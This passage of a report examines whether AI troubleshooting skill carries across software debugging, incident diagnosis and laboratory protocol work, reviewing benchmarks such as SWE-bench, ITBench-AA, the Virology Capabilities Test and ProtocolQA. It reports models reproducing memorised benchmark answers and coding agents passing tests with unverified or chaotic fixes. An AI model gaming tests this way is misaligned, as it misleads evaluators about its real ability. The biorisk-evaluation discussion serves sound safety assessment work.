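# Whether AI troubleshooting skill transfers across software, laboratory and chemical work

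## What troubleshooting is and what it would mean for the skill to transfer

Troubleshooting means finding out why something isn't working and fixing it. Programmers mostly call this debugging, but Starr and Storey (2026), in *Theory of Troubleshooting*, use "troubleshooting" for the mental work of understanding the cause and "debugging" for the whole process of removing the bug. A definition of troubleshooting that includes repair suits laboratory work better, because a diagnosis there often remains a guess until a changed procedure works.

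AI language models now repair faulty programs, explain why a biology experiment failed and suggest why a chemical reaction gave little product. This troubleshooting could come from one ability that a model uses in every field, or from separate knowledge of each field that happens to increase at the same time. To tell which, we first need to know what a troubleshooter does.

### The steps

Most researchers describe a loop. Dounas-Frazer, Van De Bogart and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the role of model-based reasoning while troubleshooting an electric circuit*, watched eight pairs of physics students try to repair a broken circuit, and analysed the work as four repeating subtasks: describe the problem, generate causes, test, then repair and evaluate. Splitting the last of these in two gives five steps:

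1. Notice the symptom.
2. List possible causes.
3. Choose a test that separates them.
4. Make a fix.
5. Check that the fix worked.

A test that contradicts a suspected cause sends the troubleshooter back to the list of causes, and so does a repair that changes nothing.

Software can run the same loop. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes down a hypothesis about a bug, a prediction and an experiment. A debugger (a tool that pauses a running program so that one can look inside) carries out the experiment, and the model then decides whether to keep the hypothesis. People don't always work in this order, however. Starr and Storey cite older work by Iris Vessey, who found that expert programmers often start without any hypothesis and explore from the difference between what the program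 does and what it should do. So the five steps describe what troubleshooting has to accomplish, but they only loosely match the order in which people think.

### Three failures

Suppose the owner of a web shop changes a price, reloads the page and sees the old price. The new price may never have reached the database. The page may also be reading from an out-of-date copy of the database, or from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the program doesn't have to work them out again. A programmer can narrow down the cause by looking up the price in the main database. If the new price is there, the save worked and the fault lies somewhere between the database and the screen. Loading the page with the cache switched off then shows whether the cache is the cause. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) lets a cache reuse an answer without consulting the original server for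 as long as the answer counts as fresh, and a programmer who knows this will find the fault sooner. If it is the cache, the fix is to delete the cached price whenever the owner changes it. A short script can check the fix by changing a price, loading the page and comparing the two. Even then, an old copy in the owner's browser may make a correct repair look like a failed one.

The second failure is biological. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA by heating and cooling a small tube 25 to 35 times. The tube holds the DNA to copy (the template), short pieces of DNA called primers that mark where copying starts, an enzyme that does the copying, and building blocks and salts. Afterwards the researcher runs the contents through a gel, where copied DNA appears as a band, but this time there is no band. *Polymerase Chain Reaction* (2012), a guide for students, advises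 ruling out human error first, such as a forgotten ingredient, and then swapping in fresh reagents one at a time.

A positive control, meaning a second tube with DNA that the researcher knows will copy, narrows down the causes faster. *Dietary DNA Metabarcoding From Animal Fecal Samples* explains that if the control works, the problem is probably in the sample, which may have degraded or may contain something that blocks the reaction. If the control fails, the likely causes are a pipetting slip, a missing reagent, wrong machine settings or a badly stained gel. The researcher can also add the control DNA to the suspect sample, and if that DNA now fails to copy, the sample contains an inhibitor. The next step is to purify the sample and run everything again. Too much template DNA can also stop the reaction, according to *Protocol for marker-free genome editing in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*,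 a set of instructions for work with yeast. In that case the fix is to use less starting material, which a newcomer would be unlikely to work out by logic alone.

The last case comes from teaching chemistry. In a Fischer esterification, an acid and an alcohol react, with a little strong acid as catalyst, to form an ester and water. A student hopes for a much higher yield but gets about 60% of the ester that the ingredients could have produced. Either the reaction stopped short, or the ester formed and the student lost some of it in the washing. *Fischer Esterification*, a handout from City College of San Francisco (CCSF), has students weigh the product before and after the washes, which helps show which happened. A gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture and measures the share of each part, also helps, because plenty of leftover acid and alcohol in the flask means that the reaction fell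 short.

From there a single fact of chemistry settles the matter. The reaction also runs backwards, and its equilibrium constant $K$ (the amounts of the two products multiplied together, divided by the amounts of the two ingredients multiplied together, once the two directions balance) is about 3 to 4. With equal amounts of acid and alcohol, and the water left in, the converted fraction $x$ satisfies

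$$K = \frac{x^2}{(1-x)^2}$$

which puts $x$ between 0.63 and 0.67. A yield near 60% is therefore about what the student should have expected, and longer heating or more catalyst will not help much. Distilling off the water as it forms will. A second run, weighed and analysed in the same way, checks the fix.

The choice of test looks much the same in all three cases. The query to the database, the control tube and the weighing before the washes each check the system part-way along and rule out a fault on one side of that point. In *Learning to Troubleshoot*, a review of research on human troubleshooters, Jonassen and Hung (2006) call this the split-half strategy and class it as a global strategy, one that applies in any field. Changing one thing at a time and rechecking after the repair also carry over.

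The list of possible causes does not carry over from one field to another. Knowing about caches does not help someone suspect an inhibitor in a DNA sample or a reaction that runs backwards. Running the test also takes procedural knowledge, which Jonassen and Hung describe as specific to one system and its tools. For people, coming up with possible causes seems to be a bottleneck. *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of people and AI repairing analog circuits together, cites research in which people came up with no more than a few hypotheses per problem, and programmers fixed bugs faster and more often once they had a list of possible causes. A language model trained on thousands of manuals starts with a longer list, so choosing among the causes may matter more for models than for people.

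### How the fields differ

Programmers can often test a fix quickly and without using up materials. Starr and Storey cite a study of programmers who streamed their work online, in which 89 debugging episodes lasted between five seconds and two hours. The programmers edited and ran their code seven times on average before they fixed a fault. The heating programme for a PCR takes about an hour by the timings in the student guide, so running it seven times would fill a working day, and each attempt uses up reagents and sample. The esterification needs about 30 minutes of heating, followed by washing, drying and analysis.

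Even with robots, a laboratory has no quick, cheap equivalent of restarting a program. In *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent controlled a robot arm. Its first attempt at pouring 20 grams of liquid took 21 minutes and $8.79 in model fees, and a workflow for making a conductive gel took four hours. The agent kept the programs it wrote, so the third pouring run took under nine minutes.

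The fields also differ in how much a troubleshooter can see. A programmer can pause a program at almost any line and read the values in it, and Kang and colleagues' system does this automatically, collecting up to 100 values from a single loop. A PCR tube stays shut during the run, and the researcher gets one picture at the end. Chemistry probably falls in between, because its instruments can identify what formed but seldom when or why. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that even a tightly controlled laboratory loop returns only what its sensors can register. Xu and colleagues worked around this by having the agent record a claim after each experimental step and check it against a balance, a camera, the hot plate's display or an electrical instrument. In one run, the agent believed it was holding a lid, but the camera images showed the lid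 on the bench. Such errors add up, so a robot that gets each operation right 99 times in 100 will still spoil nearly one in five workflows of 20 operations.

Software troubleshooting leaves the fullest written record, partly because the faulty code is itself text. Researchers often note failed laboratory runs in their notebooks, but Magas points out in *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks* that public collections of these notes are scarce. Some of what researchers know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. But this contrast with software is easy to exaggerate. Published guides cover common PCR faults, and several programmers in one study that Starr and Storey review found it hard to explain how they debug. In another, twelve professionals gave essentially the same explanations for 27 real bugs, but found four of them very difficult to diagnose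 because parts of the code lacked documentation.

For measurement, the most important difference between software and laboratory troubleshooting is how a fix is checked. A computer can check a software fix by running tests. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that success with code does not directly transfer to biology because only new experiments can rule out explanations there. A software benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) can run the repaired program, while a laboratory benchmark usually has to judge a written answer. *LabCompiler* (2026) notes that earlier tests rely on multiple-choice questions or on narrow tasks such as spotting an error. Its own test asks for open-ended repairs to protocols (written step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures) with planted faults, such as an incubation at 4 °C that should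 be at 37 °C. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) also leaves the debugging of real experimental failures to future work. A software score can therefore cover the whole troubleshooting process, while a laboratory score mostly covers diagnosis on paper, so the two scores may disagree even if the underlying skill is the same.

### Three hypotheses

Troubleshooting may be a single skill, in which case a model that got better at narrowing down faults in code would also get better at it in a laboratory, given the same facts. Jonassen and Hung cite some support for this in people. They report that skilled troubleshooters do better than other people even when working outside their specialty, and that trainees who learned how a system is put together transferred their learning better than those who learned a fixed sequence of actions.

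The second hypothesis is that troubleshooting depends on separate domain knowledge, meaning facts and experience that help in only one field. For people, the same review gives this hypothesis stronger support than the first. Experience is the most common determinant of expertise. In a study of manufacturing systems, general strategies such as split-half played only a minor part because experienced workers mostly recalled earlier cases. Instructors who taught the concepts behind one radar system could not transfer their skill to another.

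According to the third hypothesis, a troubleshooting score reflects general capability plus domain knowledge, and there is no distinct troubleshooting skill. General capability here means the single statistical dimension along which models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. In people, troubleshooting depends partly on working memory and causal reasoning, which are also used for other tasks. *BenchBench-Protocol* compared nine models on 149 tasks from nine areas of wet-lab biology (lab work in which people or robots handle physical samples). The models differed in how well they did overall, not in which areas they did best in. This fits the third hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because every task required a change to a biology protocol, and a skill at adapting protocols that applied across all nine areas would produce the same pattern.

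Whether troubleshooting skill transfers matters to people who assess dangerous capabilities. A written protocol for something harmful is less useful to someone who cannot tell why it failed, so assessors test whether models can supply that help. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's risk assessment of a programming model, includes a test of whether the model can find mistakes in biology protocols. If one troubleshooting skill serves every field, tests like this belong in the assessment of every strong coding model, because work on debugging would unintentionally raise laboratory skill. If troubleshooting depends mostly on domain knowledge, assessors can concentrate on models that have learned a lot of biology or chemistry, and developers can reduce the risk by keeping some material out of training. If it depends mostly on general capability, assessors need to watch a model's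 overall strength, and it hardly matters whether the developer sells it as a coding tool. The answer also affects whether assessors can use software scores as a warning.

### A model of the scores

A simple equation makes the hypotheses comparable:

$$S_{m,d} = a_d\,G_m + b_d\,T_m + c_d\,K_{m,d} + e_{m,d}$$

$S_{m,d}$ is the score of model $m$ in field $d$. $G$ is general capability, $T$ is troubleshooting skill, $K$ is knowledge of the field and $e$ is noise, such as luck with particular questions. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much $G$, $T$ and $K$ contribute to the score. $G$ and $T$ have no subscript for the field because a model's general capability and troubleshooting skill are the same in every field. If there is a single troubleshooting skill, $b$ is large in every field. If troubleshooting depends on separate domain knowledge, $c$ is large and $a$ and $b$ are close to zero.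 On the third view, $b$ is zero and $a$ and $c$ both matter.

If the parts vary independently between models, the weights are equal in two fields and each score has a variance of 1, the correlation between scores in the two fields is $a^2 + b^2$. For example, the correlation would be 0.64 with $a = 0.8$ and no troubleshooting skill, and also about 0.64 with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.53$. The raw correlation therefore can't be used to distinguish a troubleshooting skill from general capability, so one has to compare models of equal general capability. Among those models, the correlation would be about 0.44 with a troubleshooting skill and zero without one.

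| Hypothesis | Correlation between fields | Coding specialists | Extra training on debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One troubleshooting skill | High, and part of it remains among equally capable models | Beat equally capable general models at laboratory troubleshooting | Raises laboratory troubleshooting more than other laboratory tasks |
| Separate domain knowledge | Low, unless models gain knowledge of every field together | Do well on code; elsewhere their scores follow how much biology or chemistry they learned | Changes nothing outside software |
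| General capability plus domain knowledge | High, but it vanishes among equally capable models | Match equally capable general models, less any field knowledge they lack | Changes little, or raises troubleshooting and other tasks alike |

(A coding specialist is a model whose developers aimed its training mainly at software work.)

In real data, nobody observes general capability directly, and an average over other benchmarks only approximates it. If that average correlates at 0.9 with true general capability, controlling for it still leaves a correlation of about 0.25 in the example without any troubleshooting skill, which readers could mistake for evidence of the skill. Knowledge of different fields probably also rises together, since a developer who gathers more text gathers more on every subject. A small remaining correlation is therefore weak evidence for a shared skill.

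Transfer is improvement at one kind of task caused by learning another kind, so it concerns how a single model changes when its training changes. A correlation across different models does not measure this. Bigger models with more training data tend to do better at most things, so software and chemistry scores could rise together even if debugging practice did nothing for chemistry. Fa and Culjak, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stress that even a perfect fit to observational data does not establish causation. A correlation can also miss transfer that does exist. If every developer gave its models the same large amount of debugging practice, $T$ would hardly differ between models and would add almost nothing to the correlation, even if that practice had considerably improved each model's laboratory skill.

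An experiment avoids both problems. A researcher trains one copy of a model on debugging and another, for just as long, on writing ordinary code, then gives both copies laboratory troubleshooting questions and laboratory questions with no fault to find. If troubleshooting skill transfers, the debugging copy should have an advantage, and it should be larger on the troubleshooting questions. Comparing specialist coding models with general models is a rougher version of this test. The coding models are trained more heavily on software, but they usually also differ from general models in size, age and data, and any of these differences can hide a transfer effect or look like one.

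## Software: fixing code and diagnosing live systems

Software troubleshooting includes repairing faulty code and working out why a running system, such as a bank's payment service, has started to fail. These jobs are rather different, but both require knowledge of computers. If skill at one hardly carried over to the other, it would be surprising if either skill carried over to laboratory or chemical work.

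### How a bug-fixing benchmark works

The best-known bug-fixing benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023 and draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a problem that somebody reported and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of hidden tests that decide whether the model's fix works. One set fails on the old code and should pass after the fix. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catches fixes that break something else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

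One task concerns a function that looks for whole numbers $x$ such that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $a$ is a multiple of $p$, then $x = 0$ is a solution, but the function missed it. The issue gives an example and names the missing check, so the model has little left to diagnose. It has to find the right place in the code and add the check without breaking anything else. An issue that describes only a symptom requires more diagnosis, but resolving either kind counts as one bug fixed.

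### What running the code adds

A coding agent is a model that can open files and run commands. It usually runs the program, reads the error message, changes something and runs the program again. This loop gives the agent evidence about the cause as well as a check on the repair. In the debugging system that Kang and colleagues built, the model could try a change and rerun the failing test while still investigating. Its repairs were more often right when it had signalled that it had enough evidence. Removing the rejected hypotheses before it wrote the fix also helped.

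The loop also makes it possible to succeed without a diagnosis. Kang and colleagues point out that some older repair tools simply generate variants of the faulty code until the tests pass. Language models sometimes do something similar. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for tracing faults in data, cites AgentLens, a study of how coding agents arrived at fixes that passed the tests. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 23.2% of these successful runs were chaotic or left the fix unverified. The models also ranked differently on the quality of their process than on pass rate. Laboratory work leaves much less room for lucky guesses because each attempt can take hours and use up sample, so a bug-fixing score may overstate any skill that could carry over.

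### Where bug fixing stands in late 2026

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked by hand, was 80.9%. On 23 February OpenAI, which had published the set in 2024, announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. The task about remainders was also faulty, because its tests covered two other bugs that weren't in its description.

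That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the set, at a time when the best model was failing 19%, so a better model had little left to gain. Some models had also been trained on the answers, which could let them pass without troubleshooting. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did it from little more than a task's ID.

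OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the broken tasks passed by a model scoring 80.3% must make up at least 10% of the whole set. A model can pass some broken tasks with an incomplete fix because their tests check too little.

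Among current benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released on 27 October 2026, probably leaves the most room for improvement. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for whether they would accept a change into their own project. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum. One type of criterion is especially relevant to troubleshooting because it checks whether an agent that is told about a bug in one part of the code fixes it and also finds and fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part.

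Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode at launch with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The best score may have risen since, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports coding improvements in the company's November models. Debugging is only part of what FrontierCode measures. It also includes other work, such as performance improvements, and grades design and fit with the project's conventions.

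### Finding the cause in a running system

Large web services consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. When one fails, the programs that depend on it start failing too, and the first alarm may go off far from the cause. Engineers then search the system's telemetry for the cause, a process called root cause analysis. Telemetry includes logs (lines of text that each program writes as it runs), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and traces (records of which program called which, and how long the call took).

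Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a benchmark for this work, with 335 failures from three business systems and over 68 GB of telemetry. According to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a model gets a point only if everything it names as part of the root cause is correct. In January 2025 the best entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a purpose-built agent, solved 11.34% of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 later solved 34.9%. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the OpenRCA agent often leaves some files unexamined and tends to blame the first anomaly it finds.

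Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) is a harder test of the same kind, with 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system that runs and restarts programs across many machines. The model gets shell access to a frozen snapshot of the incident and must list the smallest set of components that caused it. In one task, users see errors on the front page of a web shop. The traces and logs narrow the failure to traffic reaching the front-end program, and the configuration files then show a network rule that blocks all of that program's ports.

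A model gets zero on an ITBench-AA task if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed components that are causes, so naming the network rule plus one component that isn't a cause earns 0.5. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. Longer investigations didn't help. GPT-5.5 took 31 turns per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 and scored only 30%. Models that investigated longer tended to list symptoms, or the tool the testers had used to inject the fault, as causes.

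Newer results are much better, partly because the scoring is more lenient. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 90 cases from eight earlier collections, including OpenRCA and ITBench, into a benchmark called RCAtlas. A case counted as solved if the first component on the model's list was a root cause. A random ranking would solve 5.5% of cases. Five published agents designed for root cause analysis solved between 16% and 53%, averaged over three mid-priced models. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, was the best overall at 77% with the same models, although it wasn't designed for this work.

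One of their cases shows why. The shop's cart program normally asks the inventory program whether an item is in stock. During the incident, the number of "connection refused" lines in the cart's log rose from 43 to 609, and successful stock checks fell from 3,205 to zero. Anyone who reads that log will suspect the inventory program. But one of the published agents can only follow built-in procedures, and when the procedure it picks has no step for reading logs, it doesn't read them. The general agents instead let the model decide where to look.

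Bi and colleagues also ran a version without the loop, in which the model read a prepared package of evidence and answered in a single call. Its accuracy was 65%, about 12 percentage points lower than when the model could investigate step by step. Most of the correct answers therefore don't depend on the loop, provided that somebody has already gathered the evidence. More reasoning effort changed accuracy by a few points at most and made runs up to seven times as long. The single-call version resembles a written laboratory question, where the model reads about a failure and can't run anything.

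*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations and found that agents which named the correct component often couldn't reconstruct how the fault had spread from there. In failed investigations, agents more often examined unaffected parts of the system, or retrieved the decisive evidence and then didn't use it. A prototype designed to address these failures raised accuracy in all fourteen set-ups tested, by between 3.5 and 35.1 points. Some of the errors therefore probably come from how the models investigate, so improving their knowledge of the system isn't the only way to reduce errors.

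Benchmark designers have started to grade how an agent reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. OpenRCA 2.0 labels the steps by which each fault spread, and *DataTrace* reports that a large share of correct answers on that benchmark were not properly grounded in the evidence. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) includes 400 cases in which an agent also earns credit for consulting key evidence.

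### The same models on both jobs

The percentages on these benchmarks aren't directly comparable. A model with 46% on ITBench-AA may be as good at diagnosis as one with 80% on RCAtlas, because the two benchmarks score an extra wrong answer differently. The gap between two models that took the same pair of tests is more informative. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives the SWE-Bench Pro scores in this table. The other scores come from the benchmarks' own publications.

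| Model | Coding benchmark | Score | Diagnosis benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 58.6% | ITBench-AA | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-Bench Pro | 54.2% | ITBench-AA | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | RCAtlas | 74–87% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.3% | RCAtlas | 74–87% |

(The RCAtlas range covers three models, including these two, working through general agents or a single call.)

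A model's lead in coding is a poor guide to the size of its lead in diagnosis, even though both are software work. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about four points apart on coding and 16 points apart on diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra has more than twice DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on FrontierCode, but Bi and colleagues place the two in the same tier for diagnosis. They found a significant difference in only one of nine comparisons between models within a tier.

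Some of this has little to do with troubleshooting. Part of Gemini's deficit on ITBench-AA comes from listing too many causes, which RCAtlas would hardly penalize. FrontierCode deducts marks for poor design, which doesn't matter when the answer is the name of a component. Results also differ between coding benchmarks. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition's coding model scores within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of FrontierCode, but gets about half of Fable's score on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

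There is also some evidence of a common factor. In RCAtlas, models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over many benchmarks, mostly did better at diagnosis. The exception was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which did worse than its index score suggested, partly because it left some cases unfinished. This pattern would be expected if diagnostic skill depended mostly on general capability. However, the index recently added ITBench-AA, so it isn't fully independent of skill at root cause analysis.

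Codex's success is weaker evidence that coding skill transfers to diagnosis than it may seem, because Codex is only the program around the model, and the purpose-built agents ran on the same models. The comparison shows that a model diagnoses better when it can write its own queries than when it has to follow a fixed procedure. It can't show whether the model learned to diagnose from debugging code, from reading incident reports or from all of its training combined.

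These results suggest modest expectations for transfer to other fields. The gaps between models differ considerably even between two software jobs with overlapping vocabulary and tools. A laboratory test differs from a bug-fixing test in all the ways those two jobs differ, and it also requires different knowledge. A software score might still separate strong models from weak ones, but a difference of five or ten points between two strong coding models is probably very weak evidence of which would better explain a failed PCR. However, four models are too few to estimate a correlation, and a larger sample could show closer agreement.

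### Can a test separate debugging from coding?

Particle physicists use simulation programs that accept only exactly worded input files. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested 42 deployments of language models (41 models, one served in two ways) on 28 tasks with such software and on three separate debugging tasks. In each debugging task, the model receives a faulty file and must give the error's location, its type and the corrected content in one attempt, without running anything. A program scores the answer.

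Deployments that did well on the twenty main tasks with a similar answer format also tended to do well at debugging. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models on a scale from -1 to 1, was 0.742. This is consistent with a strong link between ordinary software skill and debugging, but there were only three debugging tasks, and several of the main tasks also involve troubleshooting, such as diagnosing a failed run or checking a configuration for mistakes. Model size may also account for much of the link. Among the 34 deployments with a published size, size correlated at 0.737 with the score on the main tasks.

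A model could also identify a fault correctly and still fail a debugging task because of the answer's format. Most of the answers, including all the debugging answers, had to be in JSON, a standard layout of named fields. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus produced no readable JSON in three of the five tasks that Singh and Vempati used to compare formats. In the tasks where models had to write the simulation program's own syntax, 302 of 306 failed answers contained a syntax or format error, and the other four failed on the physics alone.

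None of the benchmarks described here isolates debugging from general coding ability. SWE-bench and FrontierCode mix diagnosis with writing code. ITBench-AA and RCAtlas don't require code in the answer, but a model usually still needs commands or database queries to investigate. The single-call version of RCAtlas removes even those, so it comes closest to testing diagnosis alone. But it has no matching set of questions about healthy systems, so a high score could still come from general skill at reading long technical documents.

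A better test would pair the tasks. For each function in a project, a model would write the function from a description in one task and repair a broken version of it in the other. In the notation of the earlier equation for scores, general capability and knowledge of the project would then contribute about equally to the repair score $R_m$ and the writing score $W_m$, and subtracting one from the other would leave

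$$R_m - W_m \approx b\,T_m + \text{noise}$$

where $T_m$ is the model's troubleshooting skill and $b$ its weight. Researchers could then ask whether models with a large difference in code also do unusually well at laboratory troubleshooting, given their general level.

Comparisons based on only a few tasks are noisy. If a model passes about half of its tasks, a comparison of three debugging tasks with twenty others has a standard error of about 31 percentage points, far larger than any plausible effect. With 200 tasks of each kind, the standard error falls to about five points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point advantage. Creating that many software tasks is easy because a program can plant the faults and run the tests.

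## Biology: finding the fault in a failed laboratory protocol

A biology test can't rerun the experiment, so its designers usually compare the model's answer with one a scientist wrote beforehand. What the test measures therefore depends heavily on the answer format and the source of the faulty protocol.

### One fault, several kinds of question

In each cycle of PCR, an enzyme copies the DNA, and a common enzyme takes about a minute to copy 1,000 letters. Suppose a test designer changes that minute to five seconds in a written protocol for copying a stretch of that length. Anyone who follows the altered protocol will probably see no band on the gel.

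The designer could show a model the altered step and ask whether it is correct, describe the missing band and offer four possible causes, or provide the whole protocol and ask which step caused the failure. In the hardest version, the model reads the protocol and the result, then explains in its own words what went wrong and how to fix it.

Each version leaves out part of troubleshooting. When the question lists options, the model doesn't have to come up with possible causes itself. When an error is planted in the protocol, the cause is guaranteed to be in the text, whereas in a real laboratory the protocol may be fine and the sample degraded. None of these versions lets the model run a control and revise its diagnosis.

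Options also reward guessing. If someone knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest from $m$ options, the expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge with four options per question. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on it, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). If that expert guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about half of the answers. They may have known fewer, since people can often rule out an option or two.

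### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) makes guessing much harder. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that many questions rely on tacit knowledge and that the answers aren't supposed to be findable online.

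The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, although they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own run.

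All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it is. If a model or expert judges each of $n$ statements correctly with probability $p$, and the judgements are independent, the chance of full credit is $p^n$. On a question with six statements, the experts' score of 22.1% corresponds to judging 78% of single statements correctly, and Astra's 55.8% corresponds to 91%. Astra's score is two and a half times the experts', but it may be only 13 percentage points more accurate per statement.

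An older figure, from OpenAI's 2025 card, is an average human score of 40% on 350 of SecureBio's virology questions. The subject was the same, so much of the difference from 22.1% probably comes from the format or the scoring.

Because these models have no hands-on laboratory experience, their lead over virologists suggests that much of what the test's designers consider tacit is written down somewhere, or that a model can work it out from what is. Some practical knowledge, such as how gently to draw liquid off a layer of cells, is hard to put into a question, so VCT scores are a poor measure of it. The scores also can't establish whether a model has a general troubleshooting skill, because someone who knows enough virology could judge many of the test's statements without diagnosing anything.

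### Planted errors

BioLP-bench, published in 2024, comes closer to measuring fault-finding. Its designer, Ivan Ivanov, put a critical mistake into each protocol. The model has to identify the step that causes the protocol to fail but, as in root cause analysis, doesn't have to fix it. OpenAI ran four laboratory tests on Astra, and BioLP-bench wasn't one of them.

A simpler version shows the problems that planted errors can cause. In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make small changes to correct protocols, such as altering a number, and asked ten other models whether each protocol contained an error. About half did, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. The models were right 56% to 65% of the time.

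The models differed far more in how readily they reported an error. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 16% of the errors, but 80% of the errors it reported were real. DeepSeek-R1 caught 66%, and 62% of its reports were correct. When QwQ-32B had to write out its reasoning first, the share of errors it caught rose from 54% to 89%, while its accuracy rose by about one point. A test that counts only the errors found would have shown a large improvement in troubleshooting, even though the model had mostly become more likely to report errors.

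Liu and colleagues also tested several small models that other developers had trained specially on biology, and these struggled with the same kinds of task. The researchers suggest that reasoning about procedures emerges in larger models and that extra biology training can't replace it in models this small. If so, domain knowledge isn't enough, but the specialized models were also smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of specialization from that of size. An agent that could search a library of about 27,000 protocols did substantially better than the models alone, so missing knowledge was part of the problem too. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

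ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024. Each question contains a protocol with a serious planted error and also describes the result of following it. The model has to say how to fix the procedure. The original questions are multiple-choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require short written answers, which it considers harder and more realistic.

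Nineteen scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience took OpenAI's version, and their median score was 42%. Astra scored about the same, at 41.4%. OpenAI compares models with a higher figure, 54%, which it called the experts' consensus score in 2025 and their 80th percentile in 2026.

Because ProtocolQA uses common published protocols, a model may have memorized the original and detect what has changed. A model with internet access could also look it up. In the tests for its 2025 card, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had people review every flagged case. Blocking websites does not stop a model from using a protocol it has memorized.

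*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced ProtocolQA with 125 new free-response questions. The protocols are longer and more complex, and some come from the question writers' own unpublished work. For some questions, the model must find the error in a PDF of the whole protocol. The model may name only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. Like the deduction for extra causes in ITBench-AA, this rule stops a model from getting credit for a long list that happens to include the right answer.

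Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on the original LAB-Bench across the kinds of task that the two share. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to free answers and more realistic material. They changed both at once, so their results can't show how much of the drop is due to the format alone. Still, the drop shows that a model can score high on multiple-choice questions and do much worse on open questions about the same kind of work.

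### Protocols that aren't online

OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench so that memory of published protocols would be less useful. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question is based on a realistic mistake in carrying out the protocol, such as mixing a sample poorly, and describes the failed result. The model has to identify and correct the mistake in a short written answer.

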